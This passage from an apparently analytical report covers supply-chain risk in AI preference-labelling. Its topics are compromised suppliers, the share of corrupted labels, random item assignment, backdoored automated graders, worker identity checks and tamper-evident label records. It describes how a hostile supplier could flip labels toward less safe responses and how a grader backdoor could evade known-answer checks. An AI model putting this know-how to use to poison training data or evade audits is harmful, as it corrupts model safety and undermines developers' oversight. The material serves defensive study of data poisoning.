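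A supplier's owner may also compete with its customers. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was cutting ties with Scale AI days after Meta invested billions of dollars in the company. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the phase-out had gone on for months, so the investment may not have been the only reason. Scale AI had handled only a small fraction of OpenAI's data work, which presumably made it easier to replace.

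The table shows what happens when a developer divides the work equally among independent suppliers, each with a 1% chance of being compromised.

| Suppliers | Chance that at least one is compromised | Limit on ε that holds with about 99.9% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% |

Using more suppliers makes some corruption more likely but total corruption much less likely. Robust methods can tolerate a hostile minority, so using more suppliers is usually worthwhile. However, the 1% figure is an assumption, and developers have little data to estimate it from.

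The limits apply to each subject only if the developer assigns items to suppliers at random. If one of five suppliers specialises in medicine and labels all 1,000 drug pairs, compromising it gives an attacker every label on the subject. With random assignment, the attacker would get only about 200. If the honest reward gap is 1 and the hostile supplier always favours the less safe response, the safer one gets about 58% of the choices, so the fitted gap falls to 0.34 but doesn't reverse. Random assignment also lets the developer compare suppliers directly, because they all receive the same mix of items.

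Workers at one of OpenAI's suppliers may have some choice over what they label. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a dashboard where reviewers of real ChatGPT conversations select a task and then see the user's prompt. Choosing before they see the prompt gives them limited control, but if they could abandon a task afterwards, they could keep selecting tasks until they found the subjects they wanted.

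Suppliers may not be independent either. The same person can work for several suppliers, and suppliers may share a recruiter or subcontractor. Before relying on the table, a developer should ask each supplier where it recruits its workers and which outside services it uses.

An automated grader that issues every verdict carries the same risk as a single vendor. If an attacker compromises it, ε can suddenly go from near zero to 100%. Known-answer items are easy to run on a grader, but they won't reveal a backdoor unless they contain its trigger. It is better to have people recheck a random sample of verdicts from the real test, because a trigger that affects many verdicts will then appear in the sample. Adding graders helps only to the extent that they fail independently, and AI judges often make the same mistakes.

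### Identity checks and records

If a developer limits each person to 100 labels out of 100,000, an attacker needs 50 people to control 5% of the data. The developer can then assume a limit on how many people an attacker can recruit, which is easier to judge than a limit on ε itself. This works only if the developer can prevent one person from labeling under many accounts.

Outlier workers have to submit identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company, according to Bot Mutiny. Its article describes complaints alleging that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements. 科技迷M reports that Mercor requires background checks and monitoring software. Identity checks can stop one person from posing as many, and monitoring might reveal that someone is pasting answers from a chatbot. Neither would identify a real person who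 reads both responses and deliberately chooses the worse one.

The law may restrict such checks. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Popular AI (2026) reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. A developer whose value of ε depends on close monitoring should consider what ε would be without that monitoring.

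Tamper-evident records reveal changes made to labels after raters submit them. The labelling software can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each label and immediately send it to a second organisation. If anyone later changes the label, its fingerprint will no longer match, so the developer can detect the edit. An auditor can also use these records to confirm that nobody altered the file after learning which items were in the sample. The developer needs the records before training starts because, as AI policy writer Banerjee notes, poisoned examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

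A label can be false even when its record is valid. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked a software project's publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 packages with integrity signatures. The signatures correctly showed that the packages came from the project's own publishing system. An attacker who took over a labelling vendor's system could sign false labels in the same way, and the developer would still have to recheck a sample to find them.
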